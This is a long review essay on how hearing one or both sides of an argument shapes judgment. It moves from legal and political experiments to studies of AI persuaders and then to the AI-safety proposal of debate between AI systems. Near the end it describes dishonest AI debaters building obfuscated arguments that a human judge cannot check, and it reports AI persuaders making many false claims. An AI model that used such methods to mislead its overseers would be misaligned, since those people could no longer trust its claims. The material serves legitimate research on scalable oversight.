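An opponent who speaks at the Mill Road meeting can present the objections to the roundabout in their strongest form and point out what the resident's answers leave out. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, because their own teachers would give a weaker version.

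An advocate who argues a case only for pay may come to believe it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret the evidence and what they believe about their own case. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports that the distortion appears quickly and is hard to remove. An audience with two advocates can therefore expect a committed case from each, but can't learn much from how sure either sounds.

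### Knowing that half the case is missing

People who hear only one advocate often know that there is another side, and they could try to allow for it. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested how well people do this.

About 140 students read six short legal cases adapted from real ones. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore that had him arrested after he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Thirty-four of the students, the "jurors", read the background and both sides' arguments for every case and voted individually. The others read only the background for two cases, and the background plus one side's arguments for the other four. Everyone estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the answer.

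The researchers made the missing side easy to allow for. They told the students repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, and most of them were easy to guess. The averages were:

| What the students read | Estimated votes for the plaintiff | Width of the 90% range | Average error in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
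| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students who read only one side leaned toward it, so the two one-sided groups differed by 2.8 votes. They were also slightly more confident than students who read both sides, whose ranges were about 7 per cent wider.

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed than the usual summary of this experiment suggests. Students who read both sides estimated the jurors' votes more accurately than those who read only the plaintiff's side, but not more accurately than those who read only the defendant's. The jurors cast about 9.6 votes in 20 for the plaintiff, and students who read both sides overestimated that figure by nearly two votes. Students who read only the defendant's side seem to have been lucky, because the defendant's arguments happened to pull their estimates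 down toward the true number.

"Accuracy" here also means only how well the students predicted the way informed people would vote, and informed people can reach the wrong verdict. Brenner and colleagues did not ask the one-sided readers for their own verdicts.

The loss of certainty looks like an improvement, though. If errors followed a bell curve and each range was centred on the student's best guess, the published averages imply that the 90 per cent ranges of students who read only the plaintiff's side contained the true vote about two thirds of the time. For students who read both sides, the figure was just under four fifths. Both groups were overconfident, but reading the second side made students less so.

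The lean toward one side was larger when people watched the arguments instead of reading them. In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors delivering closing speeches of nearly four minutes. Students who saw only the plaintiff's speech predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who saw only the defendant's predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9. Among the written cases, the lean ranged from half a vote to nearly six. It tended to be largest when other students had rated the two sides as equally persuasive (a correlation of −.75 between the lean and the difference in ratings). This pattern is plausible because a one-sided account of a hopeless case shouldn't mislead many people, but six cases are too few to establish it.

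#### A cheap correction

In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the students, before they made their predictions, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. The question reduced the gap between the predictions of students who had read the plaintiff's arguments and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

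On average, the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had seen. The bias therefore seems to come mostly from not thinking about the other side, and much less from thinking poorly of it. Sixty per cent of the students also said they would be more confident after seeing both sides, but in the earlier experiments, people who saw both sides were less confident.

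Even with the question, more than a third of the gap remained. The researchers also did not report how far these students' predictions were from the actual votes, so it isn't clear whether the question made the predictions more accurate. The missing arguments in these cases were predictable, but a question can't supply facts the reader doesn't have. The roundabout's opponent may have a builder's quote for twice the council's estimate, and a fair-minded reader of the resident's leaflet could not guess that.

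### Two advocates or one investigator

A town could also hear both sides without advocates by asking an official to collect and present all the evidence. Courts face the same choice between adversary procedure, in which each side's lawyer presents its case, and putting one neutral person in charge of the evidence. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that a person in that position soon settles on a theory of the case and fits the remaining evidence to it. He thought two opposing lawyers would keep the question open longer.

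In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind led some participants to expect, before the case began, that the defendant had acted unlawfully. Participants then received the same facts from either two opposing advocates or a single presenter. The earlier expectation influenced their final judgments less when two advocates presented the facts.

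This comparison is unusually relevant because it holds the facts constant and changes only whether they come from one voice or two. In sidedness experiments, the same author presents both sides and favours one of them. But reducing the effect of prior expectations does not necessarily make judgments more accurate. Suppose that the evidence in a set of cases is evenly balanced, and that 80 per cent of defendants of this kind are guilty. A judge who keeps the expectation of guilt will be right in 80 cases out of 100, and one who ignores it and guesses will be right in 50. Courts still want judges to ignore it, because convicting someone for resembling other guilty people is unfair. That is a good reason to prefer two advocates in a courtroom, but it is unrelated to how often judges find the truth. If the expectation is mere prejudice, ignoring it serves both fairness and accuracy.

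The experiment soon drew criticism, including *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973). One obvious weakness is that the single presenter did not closely resemble a real alternative to adversary procedure. In many European courts the judge questions witnesses and can ask for more evidence, whereas the participants in this experiment had to judge whatever they were given. The result therefore supports using two advocates over a single presenter, but it is weak evidence about which legal system works better.

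The participants were also given their facts, whereas real advocates have to find theirs. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied this search by controlling how much of the information people found was favourable. People acting as a client's lawyer searched harder when the early facts went against the client, but people acting as neutral investigators did not.

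That extra diligence can uncover facts that a neutral investigator would miss, but it can also make a lopsided case look even. In a dispute with 40 discoverable facts, 30 of which favour the defendant, an investigator who picked 12 at random would find about nine for the defendant and three for the plaintiff, so the judge would see roughly the true ratio. If each side instead had a lawyer who searched until eight facts supported the client, the judge would hear eight facts from each. The judge would have more evidence and reach a more moderate view, but that view would be further from the truth.

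A judge could correct for this by asking how many facts each lawyer went through to find the good ones. In the example, the plaintiff's lawyer would have to go through about 30 to find eight, and the defendant's lawyer only about 11. Lawyers don't usually volunteer this information, and nobody at a public meeting is likely to ask for it.

In their 1978 theory of procedure, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* revisits, Thibaut and Walker favoured adversary procedure, with an advocate for each side, only for disputes about how to divide gains and losses fairly. For disputes about what is true, they preferred to give an impartial decision-maker control over the process as well as the decision. Whether injuries fell at the last three converted junctions is a dispute about truth, and whether Mill Road's cyclists should bear the inconvenience is closer to a dispute about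 fair division.

### When opposing political arguments cancel

Political scientists study a similar problem called framing. A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration. For example, a hate group's rally can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public order. Early experiments typically gave each person one frame, and often found that people's opinions shifted in the direction it favored.

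Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued that citizens in a democracy usually hear both sides of an issue. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), they reported survey experiments on a hate group's rally and on government spending for the poor, in which some people heard one frame and others heard two opposing frames. People who heard one frame tended to move toward it, while the opinions of those who heard both matched their underlying principles more closely.

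This can look like moderation even when nobody has become more moderate. The following numbers are invented, and they show the percentage who would allow the rally:

| Frame | People who put free speech first | People who put order first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Public order | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 50 |

With both frames the average is exactly in the middle, but the two groups are now 60 points apart instead of 30. Each frame on its own had pulled some people away from their principles, and hearing the opposing frame as well let them return to those principles. Sniderman and Theriault reasonably saw this as a defence of public debate. But the result doesn't show that people judged the rally more accurately, since a person who puts order first will oppose it in line with that principle even if the group's previous rallies were all peaceful.

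#### Strong frames and weak ones

Opposing frames don't always cancel each other out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined when they do. Before the main experiments, they had separate groups of people rate arguments so that they could classify each as strong or weak. On a proposal to limit urban growth, for instance, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour and the economic cost was a strong argument against. A claim that voters lacked the competence to decide such matters was a weak argument against.

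Two strong opposing frames roughly cancelled each other out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, even when the weak one was repeated. Sometimes the weak frame even moved people further toward the other side, much as Hass and Linder's inadequate refutation did. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of frames without eliminating it.

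An opponent therefore matters most when they have a strong argument that the first speaker would have left out. If the opponent of the roundabout has only weak objections, the resident may do better with the opponent present than absent. However, a "strong" argument in these experiments is one that other people found convincing. When frames compete, the more convincing side has the advantage, which makes people more accurate only if that side is also right more often than not. Chong and Druckman's experiments couldn't test this because their questions about growth and free speech had no right answers.

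#### The same arguments, weeks apart

In a campaign, people may hear one side well before the other. Chong and Druckman studied this in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), using competing messages that arrived days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, as in Miller and Campbell's trial experiment. But people who thought deliberately about the information as it arrived held on to their earlier opinions and gave more weight to the first message.

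Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, also found that the best way to answer an earlier frame depends on the audience. People motivated to form a strong opinion from the first frame tended to defend that opinion against a later opposing frame, at least under some conditions.

When people heard the two sides over several weeks, most moved to the side they heard last, and a careful minority stayed with the first. Opinion therefore did not moderate as it did when people heard both sides together. Neither the majority nor the minority became more accurate on any measure the researchers used. A council that wants the cases for and against the roundabout to offset each other should put them in one leaflet or meeting, since equal space in two mailings a month apart would probably favour the second.

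### Televised election debates

Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, found no effect of televised election debates on how people voted, even though these debates put two committed opponents in front of millions of people.

Le Pennec and Pons used surveys that asked people before an election how they intended to vote, and again afterwards how they had voted. Among people surveyed sixty days before an election, 71 per cent later reported voting as they had intended. That share rose by 17 percentage points by the end of the campaign, so many voters were still making up their minds. If debates helped them decide, the share should have jumped after each debate. Le Pennec and Pons looked for such jumps around 56 debates in 31 elections across seven countries, allowing for the general rise as election day approached.

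They found no effect from the debates. Their margin of error rules out an average contribution of more than 3 per cent of the total rise, or about half a percentage point per debate. They also found no effect among people who said they had watched, in close races, or for the first debate of a campaign. Debates did not help lesser-known candidates either.

Comparing people's voting intentions with their final votes can detect effects that ordinary polling misses. If a debate wins 50,000 voters for each candidate, the polls won't move, but the share of people whose intention matches their final vote will rise. The measure would miss a debate that settled some voters and unsettled as many others, which can happen when an opponent raises an objection that a supporter had never considered. It also records only the vote, so viewers could have learned something about the candidates that the survey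 didn't measure.

Laboratory results are quite different. An experiment by Fridkin and colleagues (2007), cited by Le Pennec and Pons, found that the final US presidential debate of 2004 had large effects on how people rated the candidates immediately afterwards. Le Pennec and Pons measured vote intentions one to three days after a debate, and suggest that the effects fade quickly. If so, a study that questions its audience as soon as the advocates stop talking may overstate their lasting effect.

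Hearing both sides may still make a difference. Brenner and colleagues compared people who had heard both sides with people who had heard only one, whereas voters in a national campaign have been hearing from both sides for weeks, with or without a debate. A debate therefore mostly repeats arguments they already know. Many voters also have a long attachment to a party.

Debates seem to matter more where voters know less. Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2020) randomly chose communities in Sierra Leone for public screenings of debates between parliamentary candidates. People who attended learned more about politics, and their votes changed. Their choices also matched their policy preferences better, which is probably the closest an election study can get to measuring accuracy. But the experiment compared communities that had a screening with communities that had none, not with communities that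 heard a single advocate. It therefore shows that voters benefited from the information in the debates, but does not show that they needed two opponents in the same room to get it.

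## How people respond to a single AI advocate

Someone who argues with an AI system by text can raise the objection that matters to them and get an answer within seconds, whereas a viewer of an election debate can't interrupt and has usually heard most of the arguments before. In recent experiments, conversations with AI systems moved opinion further than human experts did, although most of the effect later faded.

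Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the effects below exclude changes in ratings that would have happened anyway.

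| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 or 14 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

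All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned as the coached group, practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small and not statistically significant.

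The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). They imposed both limits together, so the result doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more. The rules also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign that gave its staff prepared answers might do better against an AI than these debaters did.

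In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, so these conversations can influence what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire.

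However, a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, found that most of the change in opinion had disappeared. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effects on donations were no longer detectable either.

### More facts, and more false ones

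The AI systems in the 2026 experiments used the strategy that did best in an earlier, larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving plenty of facts and evidence. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values moved people by less than 8.3 points.

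Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The 2026 experiments found a similar pattern across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, where the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. That figure describes differences between group averages, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. Longer messages may also persuade for other reasons, such as giving people less opportunity to think of replies.

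Unfortunately, the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to give facts, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Claims per conversation | Inaccurate | True claims | False claims |
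|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 5.6 | 16.0% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive combination | 22.1 | 29.7% | 15.5 | 6.6 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Someone talking to the most persuasive combination would hear roughly three times as many true claims as usual, but roughly seven times as many false ones.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the AI persuades. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. An honest advocate might therefore persuade just as well if it could find enough true claims to make.

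Listeners gave advocates little credit for honesty. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This is a problem for accuracy, because an advocate for a wrong answer may run out of true arguments sooner but loses little if it can replace them with false ones that sound as good. The experiments could not measure the effect on listeners' accuracy directly, because the policy questions had no right answers.

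### What conversation adds to a fixed message

A leaflet writer has to guess which objections readers have, which is risky. In Weston's civil defence experiment, answering an objection that was new to readers made the message less persuasive. An AI system in a conversation can wait until someone raises an objection. If a Mill Road resident says roundabouts are dangerous for cyclists, the system can describe the separate cycle path without mentioning the roadworks. Research on refutation suggests this should work well.

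The best-known example is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a language model then argued against that evidence over three rounds. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that belief fell by up to 20 per cent and that the fall lasted two months. The standardised effects in the two experiments were *d* = 0.79 and 1.15, equivalent to an *r* of about .37 and .50. Like the debunking average, these effects come from comparing an argument with no argument, so they can't be compared directly with the .08 for refutational messages.

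In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time. Participants started at an average of about 81 on a belief scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
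| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. Its groups were also too small to detect a difference much below six points. Telling people about the AI's aim, for instance, may have reduced the effect by about two points, as Orchinik and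 Rand's warnings did, or not at all.

The short replies complicate the finding that more claims persuade better. They contained about a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.3 points per claim, they should have been about 2.5 points less effective, but they did slightly better. The margin of error allows for a loss of at most about 1.5 points. Perhaps the first few relevant facts account for most of the persuasion, or perhaps the number of claims affects belief in conspiracy theories differently from policy opinions.

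A single message written after the person had explained their reasons produced about 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 per cent. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a back-and-forth exchange, at least if the AI knows the person's reasons in advance.

#### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message.

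Argyle's team ran two experiments with nearly 3,700 Americans, on immigration and on what schools should teach. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes the four kinds of AI persuasion the team tried. Some people read a generic argument against their view, and others read one adapted to their demographic details. A third group debated the AI for six turns, and a fourth talked with the AI as it asked questions meant to help them persuade themselves. Opinions moved by only about 2.5 to 4 points, and the self-persuasion conversation was often the least effective.

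The amount of information could explain the disagreement. According to Petrova, the team checked that the core arguments were the same in all four versions. Hackenburg's conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include much more information than a 200-word message. If conversation helps mainly by giving the AI time to make more points, it should have an advantage in Hackenburg's experiments and little in Argyle's. But Argyle's experiments may also have been too small to detect an advantage. A 40 per cent advantage over a three-point effect is about one point, which experiments with groups of roughly 370 people could easily fail to detect.

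The kind of tailoring matters too, because knowing that someone is a 45-year-old Republican doesn't reveal their objections to a policy. Hackenburg's team gave some models the person's own explanation of their opinion, but all the team's methods of personalisation together added less than half a point on average. That explanation may have been redundant, since people could state their objections during the conversation.

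None of these experiments isolates the benefit of answering a person's own objection. Costello's team did not test a factual message written without knowledge of the person's reasons. A better test would give all participants the same number of claims of similar quality, but half would get answers to their own objections and half would get answers to someone else's.

#### Resistance, and who is right

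In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, people who had often met arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as people who had not. Those who thought the arguments they had heard were weak changed less, as inoculation theory would predict, but the evidence for this difference was slight. People with firmer beliefs may also be quicker to call an opposing argument weak, which could explain the difference.

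When AI lowers people's belief in a false conspiracy theory, their beliefs become more accurate. But AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as it did in a 2026 study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Does it help that the speaker is an AI?

People may accept correction from a machine more easily because they don't mind losing an argument to it. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes this idea in terms of "face", our wish for approval. A correction from another person can threaten it, so we respond by finding fault with that person. We care less about a computer's approval. A 2025 article by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, cited by *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), also concluded that AI sources can increase openness to opposing views.

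The results for beliefs don't show the same advantage. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced belief by a comparable amount when people thought they were talking to a human. The study of health conspiracies concluded that chatbots work despite being perceived as AI.

These findings may be compatible, since people can be more willing to hear an argument from a machine without finding it more convincing. Trust in AI makes some difference, but even people with fairly little trust in it lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by nearly 11 points more than a control group did. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that models were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased.

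### Balanced and opposing chatbots

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the experiment that comes closest to comparing message forms with an AI speaker. In it, 83 participants discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. An opposing chatbot disagreed with whatever the person said and gave a reason. A reinforcing chatbot agreed and added support, and a balanced one gave an argument for each side.

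| Chatbot | People | Changed their stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |

The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was only just statistically significant. It would not have been if one fewer person had changed their mind after using the opposing chatbot. The true difference could plausibly be between about 3 and 53 percentage points.

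The measure was also coarse. The researchers sorted answers into support, opposition or no clear stance, and counted any move between these categories as a change. Someone who went from "agree" to "not sure" counted the same as someone who reversed their view. Someone who became much less certain but still agreed was not counted. Even among people whose chatbot agreed with them, a third changed their stated opinion, so much of the movement probably had little to do with persuasion.

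The balanced chatbot, like the newspaper report on the roundabout, recommended neither position, so it did not deliver a two-sided message. The experiment suggests that an AI arguing against people unsettles them more than one presenting both sides, but it does not show whether an AI advocate should admit drawbacks or answer objections. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, even though more of them changed their minds after talking to it.

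*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* comes closer to testing concessions. It gave 3,231 people in Britain and the United States counterarguments on an issue that mattered to them. Evidence and a respectful tone made people more open to other views, but signalling a willingness to compromise had no significant effect. Such a signal doesn't admit a specific weakness in the speaker's case, so the result provides little evidence about nonrefutational messages.

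The three message forms are hard to test in a live conversation because the listener partly controls which one they get. An AI can begin with a one-sided case for the roundabout, but once the resident asks about cyclists, it has to answer, concede the point or avoid the question. Most persuasive conversations are therefore likely to include some refutation, whatever the AI was instructed to do. Researchers could compare the forms more cleanly by using fixed messages written by the same model, each with the same number of supporting facts.

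### AI against experienced debaters

In all of these experiments, each person heard one advocate. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) instead had the language model Llama 3.1 405B face 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were.

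The model won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is effectively a tie, and its average score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

Llama 3.1's tie in the debates was a weaker result than the large lead AI models had over elite debaters in the 2026 conversations. An opponent may have reduced the AI's advantage by exposing weak claims that a lone listener would have accepted. But Llama 3.1 was older than most of the models in the conversations, and the debates followed a different format. Researchers would have to test the same model on the same topics with and without an opponent to find out whether the opponent caused the difference.

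The raters' own opinions tended to move toward the side they had declared the winner, whether the AI or the human had argued it. The better performance may have persuaded them, or they may have declared a side the winner because they found its position more convincing.

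## What the findings predict for two rival AI advocates

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who make consequential decisions usually hear from rival parties, but each person in their experiments heard only one persuader. Research on sidedness, inoculation, forewarning and speaking order suggests what might change when a second AI system argues the other side. The six predictions below are inferences, because none of the studies behind them involved two AI advocates.

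### Six predictions

An AI advocate that ignores its rival's points should be slightly less persuasive than one that refutes them, because refutational messages had an average advantage of .08 over one-sided ones. The gap may be larger in a debate, because one-sided messages did worse when people knew what the speaker had left out, and the rival will point out the omissions. Each advocate does better by refuting, whether or not its rival does, but if both refute, their gains largely cancel.

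People's opinions should also shift less, on average, than they would after hearing one advocate. In Brenner's legal cases, students who read both sides' arguments gave estimates between those of students who read only one side or the other, and in Chong and Druckman's experiments two strong opposing frames roughly cancelled each other out. A weak rival is the exception, because weak frames sometimes pushed people further toward the strong one.

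An AI that speaks first should gain by refuting its rival's case in advance. In Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment, a two-sided talk kept much more of its effect after a later attack than a one-sided talk did. But the first speaker has to guess the rival's arguments correctly, because McGuire's refutations gave almost no immediate protection against arguments they hadn't covered. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments used two copies of the same model, which may be unusually good at guessing each other's arguments.

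Admitting a drawback should make an advocate more credible, as it did for advertisers, but it also gives the rival something to quote. Whether the admission helps overall depends on how likely the rival is to raise the drawback anyway. Suppose that admitting the vacuum cleaner's noise adds £10 to what a shopper would pay, because they trust the company more, but knowing about the noise takes off £15. Without a rival, the company should keep quiet. If a rival has a probability *m* of mentioning the noise, the admission takes off only (1 − *m*) × £15 on average, so it is worthwhile when *m* is above one third. The threshold is higher if the rival can do extra damage by saying "even my opponent admits". *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests a rule that would make it safer to admit weaknesses. Debaters would state how confident they are in each point, so that a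 rival could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it.

A visible opponent should act as a warning, because a judge who knows that two systems will argue opposite sides knows in advance which position each will argue for. Warnings of that kind reduced persuasion in Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis and in Orchinik and Rand's experiments with chatbots. The effect may be weak in practice, because warnings had little effect when people cared little about the topic, and someone judging an unfamiliar question has few opinions to defend.

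Whether speaking last helps should depend on when judges give their verdicts. Miller and Campbell found no order effect when people heard both sides back to back and answered immediately, as in most AI debates. A judge who answers a week later should lean toward the first speaker, and one who gives a verdict after every turn should lean toward the last. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points, because a debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end. But on Hogarth and Einhorn's account, asking repeatedly could itself cause some of those swings.

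### What cancelling out achieves

The following example uses invented numbers. A judge's belief runs from 0 (sure of the wrong answer) to 100 (sure of the right one). An advocate heard alone moves it by 9 points, roughly what AI systems achieved in the large British study of 2025. The example assumes that the effects of two advocates add up.

| | Right side alone | Wrong side alone | Both sides |
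|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments equally strong | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| True arguments 20 per cent stronger | +10.8 | −9 | +1.8 |

In the top row, the second advocate keeps the judge from being misled by 9 points, but the judge learns nothing. In the bottom row, the judge learns a little. If judges start out spread evenly along the scale, half of them favour the right answer at first, and a shift of 1.8 points raises that share to only 51.8 per cent. The share would rise by nine percentage points only if true arguments were twice as strong as false ones.

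Debate still compares well with an advocate that is right half of the time, which would move judges toward the truth by an average of only 0.9 points. But the comparison changes quickly if the single advocate is more reliable. One that is right with probability *q* does better than the debate, on average, when

10.8*q* − 9(1 − *q*) > 1.8

which holds when *q* is above about .55. So a second advocate is most useful when nobody knows how often the first one is right. That is the usual situation when people supervise a system that knows more than they do.

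If judges also resist both sides more because they expect a contest, the gain of 1.8 points will be smaller still.

### Why truth might have an advantage

The value of debate in this example depends entirely on the extra 20 per cent, and Irving and colleagues argue that something like it exists. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say it is an empirical question whether this is true in a particular setting.

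"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a game in which two debaters see a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle in it contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie for each reply, and it has to fit everything he has already said, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the rules let Alice reveal to the judge.

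Irving and colleagues also tested the idea with computer players and a simple image classifier as the judge. The players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not misreport. The classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels. When one player argued for the true digit and the other had to commit to a false one in advance, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. Without that commitment, it won 74.4 per cent of the time, so its advantage depended a good deal on preventing the other player from switching digits.

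Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. In their proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. If lying usually loses the debate, the systems should learn not to lie. Michael and colleagues note that the original proposal also had judges vote automatically against any debater caught lying. Experimenters who assign one debater the wrong answer test only whether the judge can pick the right side.

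The persuasion research only partly supports Irving and colleagues' argument that lies fail in debate because a rival can expose them. People who talked to a single AI advocate barely noticed when more of its claims were false, so a rival who points out the false ones could make a real difference, but only if the judge cares. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater whose case contained a cognitive bias about 62 per cent of the time. Of the eight judges who based their decisions on inconsistencies, only two sided with that debater. This fits the argument, but eight people are too few to rely on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society.

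An advocate for a false answer may also believe it. The language models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. If sincerity explains the advantage, a model that believes a false answer would argue for it just as well as one that believes a true answer.

### Arguments too complex to refute

The main objection is that a false case can be too complicated to refute in the time available. An advocate may, for example, make more false claims than its rival has room to answer. Irving and colleagues address this in principle with a rule that exposing a flaw in one argument is enough to win. But they worry that judges might not follow the rule, and might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the rival has shown that another was misleading.

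The harder case is a long argument with one false step that nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. In their simplest example, a quick test shows that a huge number has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater picks a value *X* and argues that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

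Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, who could build such arguments about ordinary physics problems. A debater does this by repeatedly adding a claim that sounds relevant and would support the false answer, but has about an even chance of being true. Soon even the debater doesn't know where the mistake is. If the argument has 200 steps and one is false, an opponent who has time to check ten has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because nearly every step checked in either argument is correct.

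#### Replies up to 2026

Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and the replies since have come mostly from theoretical computer science. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar with exponentially more. These rules cover only a limited class of problems.

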